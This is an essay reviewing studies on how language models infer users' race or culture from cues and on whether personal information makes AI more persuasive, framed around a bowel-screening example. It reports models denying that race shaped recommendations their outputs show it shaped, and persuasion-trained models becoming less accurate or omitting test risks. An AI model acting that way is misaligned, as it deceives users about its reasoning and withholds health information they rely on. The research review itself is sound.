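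The experiment by Yan and colleagues shows that cues influence answers through activity in the models that researchers can find and partly control. It does not show that this activity is a belief about the user, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models infer an identity before choosing films. A model that has just read about Kwanzaa might suggest a film about Black history because the subjects are related, whoever is asking.

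### Which cues change the answer

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested seven models then used in chatbots, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They sent about 120,000 simulated requests to recommend American universities or neighbourhoods. Some users stated their race. Others wrote in a dialect associated with a racial group, or mentioned something associated with it, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The rest gave no cue. The researchers then looked up the share of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

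Stating a race had by far the largest effect on the recommendations. Mentioning something associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. The researchers took the cues from lists the models had produced when asked what they associated with each race, so the models were already likely to connect these cues with race. Other cues might have less effect.

White users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, because the models' default recommendations already suited them. An assistant that makes no guess about a user is therefore not necessarily neutral, since its defaults can fit the majority, as a health leaflet written for the majority does.

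The researchers also had the simulated users ask, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When the user had only hinted at their race, the models said yes at most 7.7% of the time. The recommendations often contradicted these denials. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied that race had influenced its recommendations, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users averaged 17.1% Black, compared with 12.5% when users gave no cue. Users therefore can't rely on an assistant to tell them whether it has personalized an answer.

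Names are an especially common cue because assistants store them. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) cite an OpenAI analysis which found that the user's name was the most common item in ChatGPT's memory. They collected 900 popular first names from Facebook users in 30 countries, then asked four open models about food, clothing and traditions, with and without one of these names. Another model judged whether each answer favoured a particular country's culture, and it agreed with human reviewers on 95% of a sample of 300 answers.

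When the researchers gave Llama a Korean or Russian name for the user, the share of answers that favoured the matching country rose by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Indian names also had a strong effect across the models, but Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names often had no effect or made the answers more varied. A smaller test of GPT-4o mini gave similar results. The effect was especially large for questions containing the word "tradition".

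The models did poorly with names shared by several countries. Ali is a popular name in Türkiye, Iran, Morocco and Egypt, but answers to users called Ali favoured Türkiye more than three times as often as Egypt (7.3% against 2.2%). The study shows which country a model associates with a name. It had no real users, so it can't show whether that association is right for the person. For example, an Ali whose family has lived in Birmingham for three generations may have little connection with any of the four countries.

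A larger comparison suggests that names often matter less than this. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of conveying the same user characteristics (age, gender or race) to GPT-4o mini and six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers stated the characteristic or gave a typical name, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the background instructions that users don't normally see. In the other two versions, they included a real or simulated earlier conversation. The tasks included medical and legal questions, judging personal disputes and writing about politics.

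Weeber and colleagues checked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and characteristic. They found significant differences in 20 when the user's message stated the characteristic, nine when the model saw a real earlier conversation, and one when the system prompt contained a name. Another cue produced the same pattern of differences in only two of those nine combinations. Testing an assistant with users who state their identity is therefore a poor guide to how it treats people who never do.

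The two studies appear to disagree about names, even though both put the name in the system prompt. One explanation is that Pawar and colleagues asked about food, clothes and traditions, where culture is obviously relevant, while the tasks in the other study mostly had nothing to do with culture. The screening example falls between these cases because the question is medical but mentions a fast. A name stored in memory might therefore affect the answer more than it would if the question were only about the test.

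### How often the guess is right

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether a user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the user's message contained a cue associated with Black Americans.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
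|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt states that the user is Black | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| First name (range across three lists of names) | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | about 0% |
| African American English | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation with a Black user | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

A low figure can mean that a model declined to guess. Without a cue, GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown", while the two smaller models assumed that nearly everyone was White. GPT-5.2 may have been able to guess more often than it did.

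OLMo never classified a user as Black based on dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. A cue can therefore change an answer even when the model shows no sign of inferring the user's race. This supports the suspicion that the British and American words in Jin and colleagues' experiment changed the answers directly.

Real conversations are the hardest test of whether an assistant can infer a user's culture. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on 7,481 conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their own background. Kimi had to choose one category for each characteristic. It scored 68.4 out of 100 on ethnicity and 58.8 on religion, while always choosing the largest group would have scored 73.2 and 59.9. Kimi beat that strategy only on gender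 and proficiency in English. The researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs, so it might do better in normal use.

The topic of a conversation affected the salary advice more than the user's group did. The researchers added questions about salaries to the end of real conversations and compared the figures that Gemma 3 12B recommended. When two users had discussed different topics, the figures differed by an average of $1,678 if they belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they did not. When they had discussed the same topic, the average differences were $1,494 and $1,508, so belonging to different groups added only $3 to $14.

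Topics can still lead to different answers for different groups, because groups tend to talk about different things. In the conversations that Kimi read, for example, Black users discussed religion and spirituality more often than other users did. If a model responds to that topic, Black users will on average get different answers, even if the model never infers anyone's race. In the screening example, mentioning a fast could change an assistant's answer even if the assistant doesn't guess the user's religion.

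These results differ greatly from those of the simulated conversations, in which the probe for Gemma detected stereotypically Asian content almost every time. The main reason is probably that people reveal less about themselves in real conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) also cite earlier research in which language models were nearly as accurate as humans at guessing the characteristics of social media users from their posts. An assistant that remembers a year of conversations has far more information than Kimi had, and may guess much more accurately.

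### Small models and frontier models

All the evidence about models' internal activations comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Companies don't usually let outsiders read the activations of their closed models, so independent researchers can study only those models' answers. The experiments on university recommendations and on the six kinds of cue included commercial models, but those models date from 2024. GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 are much closer to the most capable models available, but none of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026.

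More capable models will probably infer more from the same cues, but they may not act on everything they infer. GPT-5.2 often answers "unknown", which suggests that developers can train a model to withhold guesses. But the small models also seldom named a group when users asked about their race, even when stereotypes had changed the models' activations, so a cautious reply does not prove that a guess had no influence.

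The studies also provide more evidence about American racial categories than about culture. Only the names study measured culture directly, and it treated each country as having a single culture. Kreuter and McClure's criticism of health research, that race is at best a crude proxy for culture, applies here too.

### Users who do not fit the stereotype

Even if an assistant guesses a user's culture correctly, it may be wrong about what that person wants. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of error with 1,000 simulated users. The users mostly revealed their preferences in passing, for example by asking a chatbot to polish an email that mentioned their eating habits. The study then tested whether six OpenAI models from 2025, including GPT-5-Chat, could give answers that suited each user.

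The models did best when a user's preferences matched the stereotype of someone with their background:

| Type of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matches the stereotype | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |

Many of the questions had four options, so random guessing would get 25% of those right. The users had revealed all three types of preference in their conversations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on what is common in a population instead of what each user had said.

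The disadvantage therefore falls mostly on people who are atypical of their group. In 100 questions, a user with stereotypical preferences would get about 49 suitable answers, and a user whose preferences went against the stereotype would get 33. The atypical user can expect the same kind of mistake repeatedly, because the stereotype stays wrong for them. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction might not notice, since most users could be getting better answers while this group got worse ones.

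The models were even worse at telling a user's own preferences from someone else's. They correctly answered 42.1% of questions about the user's own preferences, but only 17.5% of those that required recognising that a preference belonged to another person. If a user once requested a halal recipe for a friend, a model could easily treat that preference as the user's own.

Reply 3 in the screening example is right for the user only if the assistant correctly guesses that they belong to a particular group and that an appeal to family duty matters to them. Suppose the user is a Muslim who has told the assistant that they keep their health private and make medical decisions alone. The first guess would be right, but the second would contradict what the user had said. If the assistant relied on the stereotype, as the models in this study seem to have done, it would make the family appeal anyway.

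The study is limited as evidence about culture because GPT-5 generated the simulated users, and their preferences covered many other things, such as hobbies and travel. Better training may reduce the problem. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to keep a short written summary of what each user had revealed. Users can read and correct such a summary, but the model still answered only 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 46% for GPT-5-Chat.

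## When a group average is applied to one person

People who share a culture differ in what they value, so a message that suits the average member will not suit many others, even when the assistant has guessed the culture correctly. Better guesses would reduce these mismatches, but a moral objection would remain even when the message suits the user, because the assistant has treated them as a sample of a group instead of finding out what they think.

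### Differences within a group

In a report on health communication in a diverse society, the US National Academies found that many of the markers people use to describe groups are of little use for writing messages. They say that people receive information through their beliefs, religious and cultural values, life experiences and sense of belonging to a group. An assistant that has guessed a user's ethnicity still knows little about most of these.

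*Effectively Communicating About HIV and Other Health Disparities*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which Black participants read mock news articles about deaths from bowel cancer. Some articles compared racial groups, while others emphasised progress or the disease's impact. The comparison provoked more negative reactions and left readers less likely to intend to get screened. Among readers with high distrust of medicine, the article about progress produced stronger intentions than the comparison did, but among those with low distrust, the choice of article made no difference. A system therefore could not choose the right article from a reader's race alone.

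One response is to use narrower groups. *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads* recommends combining characteristics such as culture and age, and cites evidence that messages fitted to several characteristics work better. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because 52-year-olds from the same community still disagree about how involved their families should be in their health.

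### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects Reply 3 in the screening example, where the assistant adds an appeal to family duty. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user belongs to a certain cultural group. In that group, 60% of people see staying healthy as a duty to their family, and so do 30% of people outside it. The chance that the appeal fits this user is:

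0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

Now measure the user's intention to take the test on a 100-point scale, and count a reply without the appeal as zero. Suppose the appeal raises intention by 4 points if it fits and lowers it by 6 if it doesn't, because the user resents the assumption. The average effect is:

0.54 × 4 − 0.46 × 6 = −0.60

Among 100 such users, 54 gain a total of 216 points and 46 lose a total of 276. If users the appeal fits gain G points each and the others lose L each, the appeal produces a net gain on average only when the chance of a fit is above L/(G + L). Here that threshold is 6/(4 + 6), or 0.6.

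Even if the assistant knew that the user belonged to the group, the chance of a fit would rise only to 0.6, and the appeal would just break even. To do better, the assistant needs to know something about this particular person.

The assistant could ask users whether they hold the value, make the appeal only to those who say they do, and give everyone else the generic reply. Suppose the question lowers intention by 0.5 points because it is a small nuisance. The average gain is then 0.54 × 4 − 0.5, or 1.66 points.

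The result for guessing depends heavily on how much a misfit costs:

| What the assistant does | Average effect if a misfit costs 6 points | Average effect if a misfit costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the appeal out | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the appeal on a guess | −0.60 | +1.24 |
| Asks first | +1.66 | +1.66 |

With the original numbers, asking is best when the chance of a fit is between about 13% and 92%. Below that range, too few people hold the value for the question to be worth the nuisance. Above it, misfits are so rare that the assistant can make the appeal without asking.

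The model assumes that people answer accurately, but some will agree out of politeness. If one in ten people in each group gave the wrong answer, the gain from asking would fall to about 1.17 points. The model also uses a generous figure for the accuracy of the initial guess. In the real conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied, a large language model guessed ethnicity no better than always choosing the largest group would.

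The model also has more basic omissions. It measures the intention to take a test, which may not lead to taking one. It covers only one reply, although an atypical user could face the same misfit repeatedly. It counts any rise in intention as a gain, even for a user who understands the test and would rather not take it. It also leaves out the possibility that the assistant wrongs a user whose intention rises.

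### Being treated as a sample

Suppose the assistant correctly guesses both the user's group and how much they care about looking after their family. Its appeal to family still fits only by luck, because the assistant would have written the same sentence to anyone with the same cues, including someone who keeps their health private and makes medical decisions alone. People accept some of the values they grow up with and reject others. An assistant that infers a person's values from their group ignores those choices, even when it infers correctly.

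Presuming a person's values from a group average is morally much more objectionable than generalising about their body. Medicine generalises about bodies all the time. The NHS, for example, sends out bowel screening kits by age because average risk depends on age, and few people would feel wronged by receiving one. Age is some of the best evidence available, because nobody can find out a person's risk of bowel cancer by asking them. The age rule is also public, and it presumes nothing about what the recipient cares about. But people can say what they value, so the objection to presuming their values is strongest when the assistant could easily have asked.

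It hardly applies to Reply 2, which fits the bowel preparation around the fast, because the user mentioned the fast and the advice holds for anyone whose fast rules out drinking.

Public attitudes can't settle whether a practice is wrong, but they follow a similar pattern. Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions in Demographic Targeting*, report 14 experiments with 9,399 people and two tests on Facebook with 513,151. When people learned or inferred that a company had aimed its advertising at a demographic group, they considered it less fair than advertising to everyone, and they supported the company less. They objected less in three circumstances:

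- Belonging to the group really does predict what people want, as skin tone predicts which colour of bandage someone will choose.
- People have some control over whether they belong to the group.
- The company seems not to have singled the group out on purpose, for example because it is small and can't afford to advertise widely.

Reply 2 does well by these standards, since the user is probably fasting by choice and the fast directly affects the preparation. Reply 3 does worse, because nobody chooses the culture they grow up in, and in the worked example that culture is a weak guide to the value in question. A large AI company also can't use a small budget as an excuse. However, the experiments were about advertising, and people may be more tolerant of an assistant whose advice they asked for.

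The people who design messages may not notice the problem. Shaddy and colleagues surveyed 164 full-time business students, who did not consider demographic targeting any less fair than broad advertising.

### How people react when they feel targeted

In *Too Close for Comfort*, Derricks and Earl (2019) found similar confidence among medical staff. They asked 79 practitioners about giving brochures to groups at higher risk of a disease. On average, the practitioners mildly agreed that this builds trust (4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7) and disagreed that it makes patients distrustful (2.60). Two thirds were willing to choose recipients by visible characteristics such as race, gender, weight or age.

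Four online experiments then tested how recipients react. In the first, 157 Black and 186 White Americans read information about HIV or flu. Half of them gave their race, gender, age and social class beforehand and read that the text had been "selected for you based on the demographic information provided". The others read that a computer had chosen it at random. The text was actually assigned at random in both groups, so any difference between them came from what people believed about why they had received it.

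Black participants who thought the researchers had used their demographics rated the researchers about 0.6 points lower on a nine-point scale that covered trust and honesty. They also reported paying about 0.4 points less attention. White participants showed neither difference, although the evidence that the two groups differed in attention was borderline. Whether the text was about HIV or flu made no reliable difference, even though 36% of Black participants in the targeted HIV group named their race as a reason for receiving the text, compared with 5% in the targeted flu group.

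The next experiment, with 202 Black and 200 White participants, used a subtler cue. Those in the targeted group gave their demographics and then read only that a brochure about HIV had been "selected for you". Black participants still rated the researchers about half a point lower, but their attention did not reliably fall. People who thought they had received the brochure because of something about them were more likely to feel unfairly judged, and those who did thought less of the researchers.

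In a study of 251 Black and 223 White participants, Derricks and Earl then removed the claim that anyone had selected the text. The targeted group still gave their demographics first, but the instructions said only that they would be reading a brochure. The harm disappeared, and this group reported slightly more attention than the others. People seem to have been put off by the belief that someone had used their race to decide what they should read, since having to state it did not put them off.

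The last experiment, with 200 Black and 201 White participants, brought back the explicit wording and also measured behaviour. Black participants in the targeted group scored about half a point lower on attention, but this time their opinion of the researchers did not reliably fall. People who personally found the information relevant had stronger intentions to follow its advice (a correlation of .36) and were more likely to accept offers such as a coupon for hand sanitiser or the address of a clinic (.25). People who thought the research team considered the information relevant to them were more likely to feel unfairly judged. These correlations suggest, but don't prove, that letting people decide what is relevant would improve the results.

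In 2023 the *Journal of Communication* published a version of this work by Derricks and Earl, also called *Too close for comfort*, which reports two experiments. The first has the same design and numbers of participants as the last one in the 2019 manuscript. In the second, which Derricks describes in an article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 381 Black adults read about HIV. Half read about the higher rates of HIV among Black Americans and were led to believe that their demographics had determined the message. The other half read about HIV in America, with no mention of race. The targeted group felt more judged, paid less attention, trusted the source less and was less motivated to take precautions. Because the two halves read different texts, this experiment can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of believing that race had determined it.

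The effects in all these experiments are small, some are borderline, and other evidence conflicts with them. *Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism?* used a survey experiment to test whether African Americans would play down a health risk if a message linked it to both race and stigma. It found almost no sign of this, and the one statistically significant result went in the opposite direction. A 2025 review, *Understanding the Benefits and Drawbacks of Harnessing Identity‐Targeted Interventions in Health Contexts*, concludes that some messages aimed at a particular group achieve their goals and others reduce people's engagement. So the 6-point loss in the worked example could be too high or too low, but it would be unwise to assume that a misfit causes no loss.

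Reply 3 doesn't mention that the assistant has guessed anything, which makes it more like the experiment in which the harm disappeared. A developer interested only in uptake might therefore hide the assistant's guesses, but users can still become suspicious. In 2018, Black viewers accused Netflix of targeting them by race because its artwork for some films featured Black actors who had only minor roles. Netflix replied that it had no information about viewers' race and relied on what they had watched. As Derricks and Earl point out, viewers reacted to what they believed was the reason they had been shown that artwork.

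Feeling judged is also a poor test of whether someone has been wronged. Black participants in the first experiment of the 2023 paper felt judged even though their text was assigned at random. A user who receives Reply 3 may not feel judged, even though the assistant presumed their values from their background. If the moral objection is sound, it applies to that user too.

### Measuring identity instead of assuming it

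Some health researchers have tried to improve accuracy by measuring what a person's ethnicity means to them. The University of Michigan's *Researcher looks at racial identity as part of healthy lifestyle* describes a plan by Ken Resnicow, who helped introduce the distinction between surface and deep structure. Because African American culture is varied, Resnicow planned to sort 1,000 people into five ethnic identity groups and send them health information that reflected the differences. *Development of a computer-tailored nutrition and physical activity intervention for lower-educated women* (Romeike, Lechner and colleagues, 2016) describes a programme for women of Dutch, Turkish and Moroccan origin that was also tailored to ethnic identity.

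Some evidence suggests that such differences matter. *Cultural adaptations to augment health and mental health services*, a systematic review, describes two studies of culturally adapted treatment for Latino adolescents who used alcohol or drugs. On average, the adapted treatment did not change drinking more than the comparison treatment did. But the results depended on the adolescents' ethnic identity and on their familism, meaning how attached and obligated they felt to their family. Reply 3 relies on this kind of value, so two users from the same culture could respond to it quite differently, and a group average would not show this.

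Measuring people's values does not guarantee a benefit either. The magazine trial, *Cultural tailoring for mammography and fruit and vegetable intake*, based its cultural material on each woman's own answers. According to Derricks and Earl, breast cancer messages with this material were more effective than those with behavioural tailoring alone. *Effectiveness of Cultural Adaptations of Interventions Aimed at Smoking Cessation*, another systematic review, reports that after six months, women in the trial who received both kinds of tailoring had increased their fruit and vegetable intake by more than those who received only behavioural tailoring, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

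Sorting people into five identity groups also replaces one average with five. An assistant can answer the screening question without a complete profile of the user's identity if it knows how the fast works and, when considering the family appeal, whether the user would welcome it.

### No message is neutral

The best reply to both objections is that an assistant can't avoid culture by refusing to adapt. Every message is written in some language and relies on some idea of what counts as a good reason. If the assistant never adapts, everyone gets its default assumptions, which already suited White users in the tests by Kantharuban and colleagues.

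The usual idea of a neutral medical answer, which gives one person the facts and leaves the decision to them, has a cultural background. Guttman, Lev and Khazen, in *Ethical Issues in Health Communication in Clinical and Digital Settings*, trace this emphasis on autonomy to a liberal Western tradition. They report the criticism that it assumes individualism, while in more collectivist cultures a person's wellbeing is closely tied to that of their family and community. In those cultures, a message that mainly stresses personal choice may seem inappropriate. For some users, a reply about bowel screening that never mentions the family might leave out what they care about most.

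This is a good argument against calling Reply 1 neutral. It is a weaker argument for Reply 3, which replaces the majority's assumptions with a guess about the user that is still someone else's assumption. The premise that culture shapes how people hear a message also applies within minority groups. Adapting to "the culture" often means adapting to its most common or most traditional version, which can impose a majority view on people who have rejected it. Guttman and colleagues ask, for example, whether campaigns in societies with traditional gender roles should show only women cooking and caring for children. They also warn that urging women to cook healthier food for their families can reinforce those roles. Reply 3 might also reinforce them for a woman who is tired of hearing that she should look after herself for other people's sake.

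Developers can also improve the default answer for everybody. Any reply about colonoscopy could mention that the preparation involves drinking a lot of liquid, that clinics can discuss dates, and that some patients like to involve relatives and others don't. This makes the reply a few sentences longer but avoids guessing which users need the information.

A broader default works less well when people want incompatible things. Guttman and colleagues give the example of a bad prognosis. In some cultures families don't usually tell an elderly relative that they are dying, while modern codes of patients' rights emphasise the right to know. A doctor who follows the norm of the patient's culture may hide the truth from someone who wants it. The doctor has to find out what this patient wants to know, ideally before there is bad news to give.

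### Asking first

Health workers call this attitude cultural humility. It means accepting that their knowledge of a group is incomplete and continuing to learn from each patient, whereas cultural competence usually means learning about the groups they serve. Community Commons' *Cultural Humility and Competence* describes listening closely, engaging in dialogue and reflecting on oneself throughout life. Competence and humility can work together. For example, a nurse who knows about Ramadan has good reason to ask a patient who mentions fasting whether the fast allows water during the day, instead of assuming the answer.

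Public campaigns can rarely consult each reader, so they consult representatives instead. NCCHPP's *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2017), from a Canadian public health centre, suggests asking whether a campaign involved the community concerned and whether that community can be said to have consented. An assistant doesn't consult a community before each reply, but it can ask the person it is answering.

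Derricks advises, in the account for SPSP, that health messages draw on important cultural values rather than mere group membership. Similarly, "Does your fast rule out drinking during the day?" is a better question than "Are you Muslim?" because it gives the assistant the fact it needs without requiring the user to state a religion. For the family appeal, the assistant could ask, "Is there anyone you'd like to consider in this decision?", and a user who decides alone can say no.

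An assistant can still stereotype users through the questions it asks. If it asks about family only when a user has a South Asian name, it has already applied the group average, and users who notice may react as the Black participants did when they believed that race had determined their brochure. An assistant can avoid this by asking the same question of everyone who raises the same practical issue.

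The assistant could also ask by offering a choice of framings. After giving the main facts, it could offer to go through the medical risks and benefits, the practical side of testing during a fast, or how to discuss the decision with relatives. This answers much of the "no neutral message" reply, since users aren't limited to the majority's framing, and much of the moral objection, since they choose for themselves. But the list of options will still reflect what its writer thinks matters, and a "something else" option helps only users who know what the list is missing.

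Asking also works less well in text than in a clinic. Guttman and colleagues describe how clinicians learn about a patient's values and worries through body language and touch as well as conversation, and how hesitation can go unnoticed at a distance. An assistant may accept a brief "yes" when a nurse would have seen doubt. The question may also be unwelcome, because some families find it more awkward to discuss who makes medical decisions than to discuss the test.

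A user's honest answer about their values does not permit the assistant to use it however it likes. A user who says that their family matters to them has confirmed or corrected a guess, but has not necessarily agreed to let the assistant use their family to persuade them. It is better for the assistant to offer openly to frame the message around family than to ask a general question about values and then quietly build an appeal on the answer.

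Many users will ignore any question and just want to know whether the test can wait. An assistant can give them Reply 2 straight away and put its question at the end.

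## How much personal information adds to an AI's persuasive power

In the largest experiments, personal information made AI messages only slightly more persuasive or made no measurable difference. Much of the worry about manipulation is based on the assumption that this information helps an AI persuade people. None of the main trials tested whether a guess about someone's culture makes messages more persuasive.

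### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Claims about persuasive AI often mix up three questions, and each needs a different comparison:

- Is the AI persuasive? Researchers compare its message with no message, or with one written by a human.
- Does personal information make it more persuasive? They compare it with the same AI working without that information.
- Does cultural information add anything? They would have to give the AI the user's culture in one group and leave only that out in another.

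AI is persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations), although results varied a lot between studies.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in short online debates on topics such as school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details had 81.2% higher odds of increasing the person's agreement with its side than a human opponent without them. This comparison combines the effect of debating GPT-4 instead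 of a human with the effect of giving the opponent personal information.

That figure combines the effect of facing an AI with the effect of the personal details. Without the details, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the human's. The two effects multiply:

1.219 × 1.487 ≈ 1.812

The estimated increase from the personal details is therefore 48.7%. The researchers first reported this increase as statistically significant, but they published an *Author Correction* in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The data are compatible with anything from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so the experiment can't show whether the details helped. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still mistakenly gave 81.2% as the gain from personalization.

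### Experiments that found gains

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. They used early versions of ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 to write messages suited to a psychological trait, such as an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In 20 of 33 tests, people responded significantly better to messages that matched their own traits. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities did not measurably weaken the effect.

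Most of these tests compared messages written for different traits, so a matching message may have done well only because the others were a poor fit. The last study, with 297 people, compared personalized advertisements with generic ones. People who first saw a personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to spend $117 more on the trip, but personalized advertisements for trainers had no reliable effect. The only health messages in the seven studies encouraged exercise, and their small advantage could be due to chance.

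Many of the tests also relied on people's ratings of how persuasive a message was. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats such ratings and actual changes in attitude as separate outcomes. It cites experiments in which an AI's conversational style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured donations directly. They gave participants a ten-cent bonus to keep or share among six cancer charities, each with a short appeal written by GPT-4.5 or a human. Some appeals were written for readers of a particular age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. In the first experiment, with 658 people, these personalized appeals did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, a personalized appeal received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and a generic one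 11.1%, with human and AI appeals combined.

The researchers also showed people appeals written for someone very different. An older, religious, right-wing man might see one meant for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman. In the second experiment, participants rated the AI appeals for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 7:

| AI appeal | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Generic | 4.94 |
| Fitted to the reader | 4.93 |
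| Fitted to someone very different | 4.55 |

A correct fit did not raise scores on this measure, and a wrong one lowered them by 0.39 points. If Reply 3 in the screening example worked this way, guessing would do worse on average than leaving out the family appeal. However, an assistant would rarely be wrong about everything, so its mistakes would probably lower scores by less.

### Larger experiments on political persuasion

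Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, some read one customized using their survey answers, and others talked with the model. The messages and conversations mostly moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the customized message did no better than the generic one. The experiments could have missed a difference of less than about 1.5 points.

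A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), did find a small difference. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers personalized some conversations by telling the model what the participant thought and why. In others, they used this information and nine demographic and political details to train the model or to select its most persuasive replies.

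On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Other changes made a bigger difference:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

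The last row shows the effect of post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalization contributed about a twentieth as much as the conversation itself. Argyle and colleagues could not have detected a gain this small, so the two results are consistent.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested moral reframing, which means arguing from values the listener already holds. It was significantly less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Reply 3 uses a similar technique when it appeals to family duty, although people may respond differently to medical advice than to political argument.

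The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps accuracy falls because a model runs out of good claims when it tries to produce 25 in one conversation.

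A developer who wants an assistant to raise screening rates would probably achieve more by training it to persuade than by teaching it to guess users' cultures, but training for persuasion could also make the assistant less truthful with everyone. For example, the assistant could learn to leave out the risks of colonoscopy, as in Reply 4, without inferring anything about the user.

These results don't rule out a large effect from personalization. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made this point in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* about their earlier experiment, in which personalized political messages did no better than generic ones. They expected that more powerful models or different methods might reveal an advantage. The experiments by Matz, Salvi, Argyle, Hackenburg and Caffier all used models released by spring 2025, and the best current models may use personal information more skilfully.

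### AI messages about health

*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) is the trial closest to the screening example. It studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who said they had never been screened for bowel cancer or weren't sure. Each participant read a short story unrelated to screening, a patient guide written by experts or a single message from GPT-4.1, or talked with a chatbot. Compared with the story, the guide raised the intention to take a stool test by 7.5 points out of 100, the AI message by 12.9 and the chatbot by 13.8. Neither the AI message nor the chatbot raised the intention to have a colonoscopy more than the guide did.

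Both forms of AI tailored their content to details such as age and gender. Since no group received an untailored AI message, the trial can't show whether tailoring helped. The AI messages may simply have been better written or more encouraging. When the researchers asked why the AI message was convincing, 34 people mentioned motivation or reassurance and 19 mentioned personalization or relevance. The trial also didn't measure whether anyone took a test.

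The single AI messages often appealed to family responsibility and the example of other people, and relied on these social appeals more than on practical guidance, although 83% of the participants were White. A model may therefore write appeals like the one in Reply 3 for many kinds of user. If so, stopping the assistant from guessing users' cultures would not necessarily remove the family appeal.

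A trial of messages about vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer, had a less favourable result. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to one of four groups. One group got no message, one read government health material for at least three minutes, and two talked for three minutes with GPT-4o, in either its usual style or a shorter conversational one. The government material raised parents' intention to vaccinate their child by 0.53 standard deviations. The chatbot raised it by 0.48 in its usual style and 0.33 in the shorter one.

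After 45 days, only the government material still had an effect on intention, and no group reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message. The researchers had earlier released the same trial as a preprint, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The researchers point out in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that the trial may overstate the written material's effect, because parents at home might not spend three minutes reading it.

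An earlier trial in China may have looked more promising because of its comparison group. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave parents access to a chatbot for two weeks. This tripled the share of daughters who were vaccinated or had an appointment, but parents in the comparison group received nothing, so good written material might have worked just as well.

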